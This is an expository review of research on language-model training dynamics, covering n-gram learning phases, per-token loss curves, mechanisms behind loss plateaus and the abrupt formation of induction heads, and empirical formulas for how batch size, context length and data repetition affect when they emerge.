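Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, directly measured how models pass through these phases. They built unigram and bigram models from the Pythia family's training data, used them to generate sequences of 2,049 tokens, and recorded Pythia's loss on these sequences at each checkpoint. The loss fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose by a smaller amount until about step 1,000, and then fell again. Different random seeds hardly changed the curves, and a longer learning-rate warm-up had no consistent effect on their shape.

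The loss rises as a side effect of learning real language. Text from a bigram model makes sense only from one word to the next, so a network that has begun to predict longer-range structure does worse on it. Belrose and colleagues attribute the later fall to the network learning to identify the type of text from context and adjust its predictions. If so, the loss should fall from the start of a sequence to its end, and in the 12-billion-parameter model it eventually did. The timing fits this explanation only loosely. Some of this improvement within sequences was present by step 1,000 for unigram text, but it appeared only after step 8,000 for bigram text, well after the loss had started falling. They measured this improvement at only six checkpoints.

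In the smaller models, the loss on this text rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues suggest that small networks overwrite what they learned about n-grams, while larger ones have room to keep it. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models move further away from unigram and bigram predictions. Both findings can hold because the two groups tested different things. A large model can stop relying on word pairs in ordinary sentences and still use them when a text contains no other useful patterns. Michaelov and colleagues also cite evidence that circuits for bigram prediction persist throughout training, though they become less effective. A rising loss can therefore mean that a model has stopped using a rule in some context but still retains it.

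### Gains that look like bigram rules

Some of the improvements across the induction bump look like bigram rules, such as predicting "leys" after "urs". This is puzzling because a one-layer model can start learning such a pair at the first training step, without induction heads. One conjecture is that several first-layer components initially learn the same thing. Once later layers rely on one of them, the duplicates would be free to learn more bigrams, and the loss would fall faster for a while.

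Copying and a stored word pair make the same prediction at a repeated "Dursleys", but only the stored pair can help at the first occurrence. The changes are concentrated in repeated text, which points to copying. The rise in loss on "Potter" also fits copying better, since "Mrs" precedes many names in any large body of text, and a general bigram rule would be unlikely to favor "Dursley". A single passage from a famous novel is weak evidence, though, because a model may have been trained on the novel or quotations from it.

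The timing also counts against the conjecture. Pythia's loss on bigram text reached its low point by step 256, whereas Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in the same model family at around step 1,000. Models could still be learning rarer word pairs at step 1,000. But when Şahin and colleagues stopped rewarding predictions that copying could make, the sudden improvement on late tokens disappeared, even though their models could still learn word pairs from all the other tokens. Ordinary bigram learning may explain some individual gains during the bump, but it is unlikely to explain much of the bump itself.

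### Learning curves of single tokens

To measure rises in loss on natural text, Chang and Tu saved each of their 124-million-parameter models 222 times during training. They fitted a smooth curve to each token's losses, added up all the rises along it, and called the sum the token's forgettability. They noted that a model whose loss rises on one token may still describe the language better overall.

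A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Each run started from different random weights and saw the data in a different order, so an unlucky batch cannot explain the shared rises. The kind of text also stayed the same throughout. Chang and Tu conclude that the rises depend on the state a model has reached, and that a model can learn some things only after others.

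Loss rose more for tokens that are improbable given the four tokens before them, as expected from the sequence of n-gram phases. Token frequency alone explained 8% of the variance in forgettability, and adding the 5-gram probability raised this to 23%. Adding four more properties of the text raised it only to 27%, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

The same curves show both recoveries and lasting rises. Chang and Tu identified 269 tokens with very high forgettability but very low loss at the end of training. In 92% of them, the loss jumped by more than 2.5 bits (1.7 nats, which cuts the probability to less than a fifth) and later came back down. One of their examples of high forgettability is "lane" in a text about a program called "fastlane", where the preceding token is "fast". Plausibly, bigram learning pushed the model towards more common continuations of "fast", and copying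 from the earlier "fastlane" later corrected this. Such complete recoveries are rare. The 269 tokens were in the top 5% for forgettability and the bottom 5% for final loss, and about 2,500 of the million tokens would fall in both groups if the two measures were unrelated.

One analysis examined 122 tokens with extremely low 5-gram probabilities that the models seemed to learn unusually early. In 89% of these, the loss reached its minimum within the first 1,000 steps, then rose by more than 2.5 bits and fluctuated for the rest of training. On almost all of these tokens, the models never did much better than chance. The early minimum came from the unigram phase, when a model gives every common word some probability regardless of context.

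In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) looked for such patterns in the much larger OPT models, which have 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They followed 102,350 tokens from books and fitted a straight line to each token's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) over the later part of training. A token counted as rising if the slope was positive and statistically significant, and as stagnant if its perplexity stayed within 5% of its average. About 60% of tokens counted as rising, falling or stagnant, and the stagnant ones were mostly function words and punctuation.

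Xia and colleagues selected tokens on which the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept getting worse after the first tenth of training. On these tokens, perplexity in larger models first rose and then fell. Some of this contrast comes from selecting tokens by the smaller model's results, but chance would not make the larger models also get worse on them before improving. For most groups of tokens, the perplexity curves of different models nearly coincided when plotted against overall validation perplexity. The point at which a token's loss changes direction therefore seems to depend more on how good the model has become than on its size.

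Xia and colleagues could not identify what the rising tokens had in common, and neither part of speech nor position in the text set them apart. They also report that everything they examined changed steadily, with no phase change. That finding has little bearing on induction heads, because the first checkpoint of their largest model was saved after about 8 billion tokens of training, later than the window that Olsson and colleagues identified. Their results do show that a token's loss can rise and recover without an abrupt transition.

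They also generated text on which a lasting rise in loss is clearly an improvement. At each step, they picked words that a 125-million-parameter model gave a higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The results were grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, the day wasn't all that great". The 1.3-billion-parameter model got better at predicting this text at first, then worse as it learned that people seldom write this way.

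### Telling overuse from a lasting cost

A loss that rises and then recovers does not necessarily mean that the model temporarily overused a rule. For the second "is" in "What the problem is is unclear", the bigram rule was correct given only the previous word, and the loss fell again because the model learned something better. Establishing overuse requires comparing the model's probabilities with how often the predicted words follow in contexts of that kind.

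Overuse does seem to be common early in training. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar and found that they over-generalised from the start and corrected this only gradually. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) describes a mechanism that could produce such a correction. A model learned many German three-token sequences in an early transition, at about the same time as it developed a neuron that detects German text. Its predictions of these sequences hardly depended on the neuron at first, but gradually came to depend on it over the rest of training. In this way, a rule that a model first applies regardless of context can become tied to the contexts where it works.

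The correction is sometimes incomplete. In Michaelov and colleagues' regressions, word frequency still had a positive weight late in training, even after they controlled for 5-gram probability. The models still gave common words more probability than the preceding four words justified, and smaller models did so more than larger ones.

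## Why is there a flat stretch and then a sudden drop?

A circuit such as the induction head has at least two parts, and neither lowers the loss much without the other. The model can't use the information from a previous-token head until an induction head exists, and an induction head can't find matches until a previous-token head supplies its keys. Each part therefore gets only a weak gradient early in training, and that gradient strengthens as the other part develops. This is the simplest explanation of why a circuit can take a long time to appear and then appear quickly. Experiments on small transformers support it, but they also show that simpler solutions learned during training can speed up or slow down the circuit's formation.

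### Two parts that work only together

Let a and b be the strengths of the two parts, and suppose the model is right only when their product is 1:

L = (1 − ab)² / 2.

Gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab),

so each part learns at a rate proportional to the strength of the other. If a and b start equal they stay equal, and their product s = ab follows

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs out of room. Starting from s₀, the product reaches one half at

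t = ½ ln[(1 − s₀)/s₀].

With a = b = 0.01, s₀ is 0.0001 and the half-way point comes at t = 4.6. The rise from 10% to 90% takes ½ ln 81, or 2.2, for any starting value below 10%. A smaller starting value therefore lengthens only the wait before the drop. If s₀ is 10⁻⁸, the half-way point comes twice as late, at t = 9.2, but the rise still takes 2.2.

By t = 2, s has grown to about 55 times its starting value, but the loss has only fallen from 0.500 to 0.495. By t = 6, the loss is 0.002. The loss never rises, as under any gradient flow. It falls at a rate of 2s(1 − s)², which rises to its maximum at s = 1/3, so the drop is a real acceleration and not an effect of a logarithmic axis.

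If b is fixed at 1 from the start, da/dt becomes 1 − a and the loss decays exponentially, fastest at the beginning, so there is no flat stretch. This suggests testing whether the flat stretch also disappears when a network is given one part of the circuit ready-made.

Adding a third part makes the wait much longer. For L = (1 − abc)²/2 with all three starting at 0.01, the halfway point comes at about t = 99, instead of 4.6 with two parts, while the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.0.

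### Supplying the parts ready-made

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each training sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matches one of the first two. The model has to give the label of the image it matches. The labels come from a set of five and change at random from sequence to sequence, so the model has to read them from the context.

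The loss first settles at about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because the model splits its probability evenly between the two labels it has just seen. Later, as induction heads form, the loss drops to nearly zero and accuracy reaches 99.99%.

To find out which parts of the circuit delay each other's learning, Singh and colleagues "clamped" some of them. They fixed chosen activations, from the first training step, at the values a finished circuit would produce, and trained the rest as usual. They used a version of the model with a single working head in the second layer. In that version, the drop normally lasted about 200,000 iterations.

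- Giving the model perfect attention to the previous token hardly changed the shape of the curve.
- Giving it everything the first layer contributes shortened the drop to about 75,000 iterations, but there was still a drop.
- Giving it the copying step left a short plateau and a drop of about 50,000 iterations.
- Giving it the whole matching operation, so that it only had to learn to copy, produced a smooth exponential decline with no plateau.
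- Giving it the first layer and the copying step, so that it only had to learn to match queries to keys, also produced a more nearly exponential decline.

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: one in the first layer that attends to the previous token and passes it on, one that matches queries to keys, and one that copies the label to the output. Researchers had often assumed that copying was easy to learn and had focused on matching.

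Experiments that changed the data support the division. The model took longer to learn matching, but not copying, when there were more classes of characters, and longer to learn copying, but not matching, when there were more labels. Either change delayed the drop in the full model, as expected if the slowest part delays the rest.

The product model does not fit all of these results. In its symmetric form, supplying one of three parts removes most of the flat stretch but leaves the length of the drop about the same. In the real network, the drop also shortened by more than half. This could be because the parts learn at different speeds, since parts of a transformer need not learn at the same speed.

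Extra heads can also shorten the flat stretch, even if the finished model hardly needs them. Each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task with the others switched off throughout training, but the loss then dropped later than in the full network.

### Where the first push comes from

If a and b both start at exactly zero, neither ever moves, because the gradient there is zero even though the loss is higher than anywhere else on the path to the solution. Such a point is called a saddle point, since the loss surface curves down in some directions and up in others. A transformer is less stuck than this. When an attention head scores all tokens equally, the softmax spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, so a little of the right information gets through from the start.

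Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied a case where this can be written out. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. It sees eight items, each followed by one of 32 possible labels, and then has to label another item from a class it has just seen. Its accuracy rises slowly from 1/32 to about 1/8 as it learns to guess among the labels in the context, and then jumps. At the jump, the first layer starts to attend from each label to the item before it, and the second layer from the final item to the correct label.

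Reddy condenses this into a loss with three parameters. For n pairs in the context and m possible labels,

L = ln[1 + (n − 1)e^(−z) + (m − n)e^(−z′)],

z = ξ(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2n),

z′ = ξe^y/(e^y + 2n),

y = αe^β/(e^β + n).

The parameter β controls how much each label attends to the item before it, α controls how strongly the second layer uses that information to find a match, and ξ controls how well the classifier turns what it receives into a label. β acts only through y, where α multiplies it, and y matters only to the extent that ξ is above zero.

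When all three parameters are zero, only ξ has a nonzero slope, of size (m − n)/[m(2n + 1)], or 0.044 for n = 8 and m = 32. As ξ grows, the loss falls from ln 32 (3.47 nats) towards ln 8 (2.08), the loss from guessing among the eight labels present. α then gains a slope proportional to ξ and roughly to 1/n², and as α grows, β gains a slope too. Each parameter learns at a rate set by the ones before it, much as a and b do in the product model, except that here ξ has a slope even when all three are zero.

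Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derive a similar sequence from the weights of a transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. In their "disentangled" transformer, each attention layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different pieces of information never overlap. The task is again to label an item after seeing N item-label pairs, but with a squared-error loss.

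They prove that when training starts from zero weights, the network stays within 19 dimensions, however many weights it has. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the items leaves the distribution of the training data unchanged, so the average gradient must also stay unchanged, and only very simple matrices have that property. In their experiments, only three of the 19 quantities grew large, and together they form an induction head. Training with the other 16 held at zero gave nearly the same curve, slightly faster.

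For the three-parameter version, they prove that the model learns the output step first, then matching in the second layer, then attention to the previous item in the first layer. Before attention is trained, the second layer returns an average of everything in the context. The correct label makes up about 1/N of that average, which is enough for the output step to learn in time proportional to N. Matching also depends on the first layer bringing each item to its label, which uniform attention does only with a strength of about 1/N. The two factors of 1/N multiply, so matching takes time proportional to N². Once matching is learned, the first layer gets a strong gradient and learns quickly.

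The wait has different causes in the two-factor model and this one. In the first, the parts start out too weak to help each other, and the wait depends on the logarithm of their starting size. In the second, the weights can start at zero, and the wait depends on how much irrelevant context dilutes the signal, growing about fourfold when N doubles. Muşat and colleagues confirmed this growth in simulations. However, the proof assumes perfectly distinct inputs, training by gradient flow, and a query that always refers to the last pair.

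### Simpler solutions that come first

The plateaus in these tasks lie well below the loss of an untrained network because the model has already learned a partial solution, such as guessing among the labels it has seen. This partial solution sets the loss at the plateau and might also affect how long the plateau lasts. Dependence between parts explains why the model stays there so long.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, examined this with Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Every training sequence comes from a different chain with its own random probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. The best method is to count what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. With k possible symbols, the estimated probability that j comes after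 i is

(cᵢⱼ + 1)/(Nᵢ + k),

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i so far and Nᵢ is the number of times anything has followed i. If A has followed the current symbol six times out of ten and there are three symbols, the estimate is 7/13, or 0.54. A head that does this is a statistical induction head, since it averages over all the matches instead of copying one.

A simpler but worse method is to count how often each symbol has occurred in the sequence and ignore the order. This unigram rule uses frequencies within one sequence, unlike the corpus-wide frequencies that language models approximate early in pretraining.

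Transformers with two attention layers went through three phases on this task. They first gave every symbol the same probability, then quickly came close to the unigram rule, and then improved only slightly for a long time before their loss dropped to near the best possible value. Ten runs with different random seeds showed the same pattern, though the timing of the second drop varied somewhat. One-layer models stayed at the unigram level even with eight times as much training. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, the loss levelled off at both the unigram and the bigram level along the way.

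To test whether the unigram rule causes the delay, Edelman and colleagues trained models on two-symbol chains where both symbols are about equally common in the long run, so counting them helps little in predicting the next one. These models learned the bigram rule much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original mixture of chains.

They also analysed a simplified model that suggests a reason. The first gradient step pushes the second layer towards the correct solution, but it pushes the first layer towards attending to the current token instead of the previous one. With the first layer attending to the current token and the second layer barely changed, the model computes the unigram rule. The first layer doesn't learn to attend more to the previous token until the second step, after the second layer has moved. The strong initial push towards the current token disappears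 on data where unigram counts are useless.

The experiment on full transformers is less conclusive than it looks, because the chains without unigram information also have a stronger correlation between neighbouring symbols. Given how these chains are generated, the mean squared correlation between one symbol and the next is about 1/3. It is 1/6 in the standard task, where the two transition probabilities are independent and uniform, and only about 0.01 at the other extreme of the comparison, where counting symbols is nearly optimal. For models trained on the chains without unigram information, the bigram rule therefore offered a larger improvement and the unigram rule a smaller one, and either difference could make them learn faster.

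Reddy found the opposite effect when he reduced the number of possible labels to eight and put all eight in every context. Guessing among the labels in the context was then no better than guessing among all labels, so the simple solution disappeared. Only two of six runs found the induction solution. The other four improved slowly and ended at a worse loss. The reason, according to his formula, is that when m = n the slope for ξ is also zero at the start, so the network begins at a true saddle point. Copying itself is probably not the obstacle, since Singh and colleagues found that it is easier to learn with fewer labels.

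These results are compatible if the effect of a simple solution depends on which parts of the model it trains. Guessing among the labels in the context trains the classifier to read labels out of whatever attention returns, and the induction solution needs the same classifier. The unigram rule for Markov chains moves the first layer towards the current token, and the model has to undo that before it can use the previous token. A simple solution should therefore help in the first case and delay learning in the second. On this reading, the slight speed-up that Muşat and colleagues saw when they removed the 16 unneeded parameters would reflect mild interference, while the output step clearly helps. No one has tested this reading directly, which would require both kinds of simple solution in one task.

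### Is attention the slow part?

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines what changes inside a network while its loss is flat. In the main task, the model reads 16 numbers and then writes 16 outputs. The first output repeats the first number, and each later one is the sum of two neighbouring input numbers, modulo 17. A transformer with one layer and one head can solve this perfectly. Its loss still plateaus and then drops suddenly, even though there is no second layer that could cause the delay.

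During the plateau, the model gets the first output right, which only requires copying, but gets most of the others wrong. It tends to repeat the same number. About 50 steps into training, roughly 80% of its outputs equal the next one, and its internal vectors at different output positions point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. The share of attention on the correct input positions grows steadily, including between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly changes.

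Hidden progress of this kind does not show that attention causes the plateau, because both parts of the two-factor model grow throughout the plateau and measuring either would show similar progress. Interventions on attention are better evidence of its role. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start of training, the model learned faster and its internal vectors never became as similar. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau.

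They also took components from a fully trained model, froze them and retrained the rest from scratch. There was no significant plateau when they froze the attention pattern, but the plateau remained when they froze either the MLP or the embeddings and output layer.

If the attention pattern and the MLP were the two factors a and b, supplying either one should have removed the plateau. The result rules out the simplest version of the product model for this task and suggests that attention is the bottleneck. But attention contains products of its own. The score between two positions depends on the query matrix times the key matrix, and the effect on the output depends on two more matrices that carry the attended information forward. Attention may be slow to learn because these factors have to grow together. Retraining the one-layer model with the query and key matrices merged into one would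 show how much of the plateau comes from their product.

Softmax attention is another possible cause, because its gradients can become very small. It cannot be necessary, since Gopalani and Hu's main experiments used linear attention, which has no softmax. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024), they and Ekdeep Singh Lubana had already pointed out that small softmax gradients explain why a plateau might last longer, but not why the drop that ends it is sudden.

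The explanations differ most clearly in what should shorten the plateau. If the parts start too weak to help one another, larger starting weights should make the drop come earlier. If irrelevant context dilutes the signal, shorter contexts should make the drop come earlier, and the starting weights should matter less. If a competing solution delays the final one, making the competing solution useless should help even when the reward for the final one stays the same. Edelman and colleagues came closest to testing this, but the reward also changed in their experiment. If attention is slow to learn for some reason unrelated to products, a network should still have a plateau when only one factor of the attention calculation is left to learn. The clamping results are evidence against this last explanation, at least for induction heads, because matching alone and copying alone were each learned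 without a clear plateau.

### From synthetic tasks to text

In all these tasks the model has one thing to learn, so the loss stops falling until the model learns it. A language model has thousands of things to learn at once, and its loss keeps falling before the induction bump. Finding the flat stretch requires a narrower measurement, such as how much the model benefits from context beyond the first 50 or so tokens. In the models of Olsson and colleagues, this benefit stayed small until the bump, a pattern that resembles a plateau at a partial solution.

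One of their experiments on text is also close to clamping, because the "smeared" keys do much of what a previous-token head does. With these keys, the two-layer model still went through the transition, but earlier. Singh and colleagues similarly still saw a drop after supplying the entire first layer. The text result suggests that, as in the synthetic task, some of the dependence is between matching and copying, not only between the two layers.

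Previous-token heads may depend much less on induction heads in text than in synthetic tasks. To predict a word from the two words before it, a model needs information about the previous position, even if nothing in the text repeats. The previous-token head could therefore form early, which would shorten the time before induction appears and could reverse the order that Muşat and colleagues derived, in which the first layer is learned last. Another difference, which Reddy points out, is that many language models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to write them out. This may align the output with the labels from the beginning and make the slow first phase he describes unnecessary.

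Gopalani and Hu looked for some of these signs in real language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between internal vectors at different positions started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. For many prompts, the models repeated one token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

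The same symptoms occur in pretraining but may have a simpler cause there. Pythia passes through a unigram phase in its first few hundred steps. A model in this phase predicts nearly the same thing at every position, so its internal vectors will look alike. The evidence that slow attention learning prolongs a plateau still comes from synthetic tasks, where researchers knew the correct attention pattern and could impose it.

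## What sets the time and the sharpness of the transition?

Estimates of when induction heads form range from 64 million training tokens to several billion. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the number of sequences per batch and the number of tokens per sequence. The training text matters too, because a model gains little from copying unless patterns recur often and reliably.

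The most direct evidence comes from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained GPT-2-style models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text each. Batches ranged from 4 to 512 sequences and contexts from 4 to 2,048 tokens. They recorded the highest prefix-matching score of any head at each of 30 checkpoints, then fitted three straight lines to the resulting curve, covering its flat start, steep rise and levelling-off. The onset is the point where the first two lines meet, and the slope of the second line measures how sharp the transition is.

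Larger batches moved the onset to an earlier update but had no consistent effect on the slope. Longer contexts made the onset earlier and the rise steeper. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and more than 95% of such contexts contain no repeated pair of tokens.

To separate the effect of repetition from that of context length, Aoyama and colleagues kept batch size and context length fixed and selected natural passages so that 30% to 100% of them contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the rise steeper, and at 30% no heads formed. The onset did not change significantly, but the correlation between repetition and onset was −0.64 across only seven settings, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

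Their plots show training on a logarithmic axis, so an unchanged slope means that the number of updates the rise takes is proportional to the onset time.

### A formula for the onset

For B sequences per batch and C tokens of context, the number of updates before the onset is approximately

U = T / (B^0.37 C^0.62), with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000.

Each update processes BC tokens, so the number of tokens before the onset is

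N = T B^0.63 C^0.38.

Both exponents in the second formula would be 0 if only the total number of tokens mattered, and 1 if only the number of updates mattered. The fitted values lie in between, so whether a setting makes the heads form "earlier" depends on whether time is measured in updates or tokens. Doubling the batch size cuts the updates needed by 23% but raises the tokens needed by 55%. Doubling the context length cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

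The fit covers 35 models, including six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Model size had no significant effect on the onset. The 95% confidence interval for its exponent runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a model ten times larger could reach the onset between 26% sooner and 33% later. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of .986, but this was measured on the same models used to fit the constants. When Aoyama and colleagues held out a fifth of the models at a time, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the number of updates.

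They also repeated six settings with three random seeds each. The averages, converted here from logarithms, show that the effects weaken as batches and contexts grow:

| Sequences per batch | Tokens of context | Updates before onset | Tokens before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million |
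| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million |

Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 sequences reduces the number of updates before onset by only 16%, whereas the formula predicts 40%. Checkpoints beyond 100 million tokens are 100 million tokens apart, so the last two onsets in the batch-size comparison are imprecise. But the effect of context length also weakens, and the onsets in that comparison all fall where checkpoints are at most 10 million tokens apart. A single power law therefore summarizes the tested range well, but extrapolating from it is risky.

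### Checking the formula against other models

The next two predictions are not in the paper. They come from putting other models' settings into its formula.

Pythia uses B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, which gives a predicted onset at about 0.82 billion tokens, or step 390. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in these models at around step 1,000. Both can be right, because a score that starts to climb at step 390 may still be low at the step-512 checkpoint and clearly high at the next one, step 1,000. This is a weak test, however, because the constants were determined partly from Pythia models.

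The small models of Olsson and colleagues are a better test of the formula. With a context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step, B is about 128, and the predicted onset is about 0.37 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues reported a window of 1 to 3 billion tokens, so the prediction is too early by a factor of roughly 3 to 8.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of onset. The formula predicts the start of the rise, so it is fairer to compare its prediction with the lower end of the reported window. Using a later milestone narrows the gap only a little. Aoyama and colleagues separately fit the point at which a model's accuracy at completing repeated random sequences starts to rise sharply, and that fit gives 0.54 billion tokens.

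Learning-rate warm-up could explain more. Olsson and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens, compared with only about 10 million in the models behind the formula. If the warm-up was linear, the peak rates were equivalent, and progress depended only on the sum of the learning rates so far, then matching 0.37 billion tokens at the full rate would take √(2 × 1.5 × 0.37), or about 1.05 billion tokens, just inside the reported window. The last assumption is doubtful, though, since a longer warm-up had no consistent effect on the n-gram curves of Belrose and colleagues.

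A context of 8,192 tokens is also four times the longest one in the fit, and the benefit of longer contexts was already shrinking at 2,048. Differences in the training text seem a less likely cause. The web text used to fit the formula was the least repetitive of the four corpora that Aoyama and colleagues compared, and more repetitive text should, if anything, make heads form sooner.

### How often and how reliably patterns repeat

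The view that properties of the data decide whether a model learns from its context goes back to *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). The models in that paper had to label an image after seeing several labelled ones. They could do this by reading labels from the context or by storing each class's label in their weights. Burstiness, in which items from one class cluster together within a sequence, favoured reading from context and discouraged storage in the weights. Variation within classes and changing class memberships had the same effects. Models did both well only when trained on a Zipfian distribution, which has a few very common classes and many rare ones.

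Aoyama and colleagues split burstiness into two quantities that apply to ordinary text. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so frequency is 0.4. A is followed by B both times, and E by F, but the second B is followed by a different token and the second F ends the sequence. Two of the four repeats therefore count as reliable, and reliability is 0.5.

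They then generated 64-token sequences from the word-pair statistics of web text, imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each, and trained 60 models on different combinations. The fitted boundary between success and failure is

P_B = 0.156 P_A^(−0.378),

where P_A is frequency and P_B is reliability. At a frequency of 0.9, the required reliability is 0.16. It is 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and 0.89 at 0.01. The boundary marks a predicted prefix-matching score of one half, so weaker heads can form slightly below it.

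Reliability matters more than frequency. Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 whenever reliability was at least 0.3, but they never formed at a reliability of 0.1, even when frequency was 0.9. Heads therefore formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not at the reverse, although both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs.

The cost of wrong copies suggests why. Suppose that the model would otherwise give the copied token a probability of 0.02, as in the earlier example of copying, and that it learns to copy with ideal confidence. Its average gain at each repeated token is then

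r ln(r/0.02) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − r)/0.98],

where r is reliability. That is 3.20 nats for r = 0.9 but only 0.08 for r = 0.1. Multiplied by frequency, the possible reduction in average loss is 0.32 nats per token in the first case and 0.08 in the second. The same number of successful copies is worth about four times as much when fewer failures surround them.

Induction heads formed on the web text with a 64-token context, even though the text's averages fall short of the boundary. In 64-token stretches, frequency averages 0.17 and reliability 0.07. At that frequency the boundary requires a reliability of 0.30, or about 0.23 after allowing for the first halves of the artificial sequences, which contain no repeats. A likely explanation for the mismatch is that repetition in real text is uneven. A rare surname may be a much better guide to what follows than a repeated "the", and some passages repeat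 far more than others. The artificial sequences applied one rate to every token, so the model could not learn to copy only where copying is reliable. The boundary is therefore better evidence for the relative importance of frequency and reliability than for a minimum that a real corpus must meet.

### What fully synthetic text adds

To find out which other properties matter, Aoyama and colleagues designed nine artificial languages with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The languages differ in whether each token affects the next one (local dependency), whether tokens fall into categories with similar successors, and whether overall token frequencies follow a uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian distribution.

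No language produced induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.1, but every language with local dependency did when both were 0.9, regardless of categories or distribution. The other properties mattered only near the boundary between these outcomes. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in the Zipfian language with both local dependency and categories. This agrees with Chan and colleagues on the value of a Zipfian distribution, although the evidence comes from one language at one setting.

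It is less clear whether local dependency is necessary. Models trained on languages without it never developed induction heads, as measured by the prefix-matching score. But with heavy repetition, some of these models did well on other measures, including completing repeated sequences, and the reason for the mismatch is unknown. The repetition also made tokens in these languages depend on each other. Predictability is another confounder, because the languages without local dependency had conditional entropies of 9.5 to 13.3 bits, compared with 6.2 to 6.5 bits for the others.

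### When longer contexts delay the transition

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found the opposite effect of context length. Their models read a list of key–value pairs followed by one of the keys, and had to give the matching value. The number of training steps needed to reach 5% accuracy was approximately

0.55 V^0.79 P^2.25,

where V is the vocabulary size and P the number of pairs. Doubling the number of pairs made the wait almost five times as long.

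They explain the delay with a simpler task in which one of T tokens determines the answer and attention starts out uniform. Let w be the strength of the output weights in the right direction, a the extra attention score of the relevant token, d the dimension of the inputs and R the number of times the relevant token occurs. Early in training,

dw/dt = λ(1 + a) and da/dt = λw, with λ = R/(T√d).

The solution is w = sinh(λt) and a = cosh(λt) − 1, so the early course of learning depends only on λt. Doubling the context length doubles the time learning takes, and doubling the number of relevant tokens cancels this delay. Associative recall requires two such attention patterns, one to join each value to its key and one to find the matching key. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that this is why the exponent for the number of pairs is close to 2. Muşat and colleagues proved quadratic growth for their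 idealised model, which is consistent with this explanation. They also suggest that burstiness works by shortening the effective context.

Repeating the queried key within the context made recall emerge up to four times sooner, but too much repetition led some models to learn shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value, that fail when nothing repeats. The optimizer also affected the timing. When a one-layer transformer was trained on a version of the simpler task, the wait before the transition grew almost in proportion to context length under plain stochastic gradient descent (an exponent of 1.07) and more slowly under Adam (0.57).

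Aoyama and colleagues reconcile the two results by separating three effects of a longer context. A longer context provides more tokens per update and contains more repeated pairs, but it also makes the right earlier token harder to find. In ordinary text, the first two effects seem to outweigh the third. In the recall task, only the final answer counts toward the loss, so extra pairs add distractors without adding predictions to learn from.

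Longer contexts also delay induction heads in ordinary text when training is measured in tokens, so the conflict exists only when it is measured in updates.

The six repeated settings offer some evidence that harder retrieval matters in text too. Starting from 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, doubling the context reduced the number of updates by 11%, while enlarging the batch from 16 to 128 sequences reduced it by about 33% per doubling. Doubling either one doubles the tokens per update, so the longer context must have had an offsetting disadvantage. This may be harder retrieval, or it may be that tokens from the same document are more alike than tokens from different ones and so add less new information to each update. In a separate series with 128 sequences per batch and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the onset may have moved later at the longest contexts, but Aoyama and colleagues say it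 is unclear whether this reversal is systematic.

### Does an earlier onset give a better model?

The models with the earliest onsets did not have the lowest loss after a billion tokens. With a context of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch from 4 to 64 sequences moved the onset to an earlier update and lowered the final validation loss. Increasing it beyond 64 moved the onset little further and raised the loss again. The plot of final loss against onset is therefore V-shaped. Varying the context length gave a similar shape.

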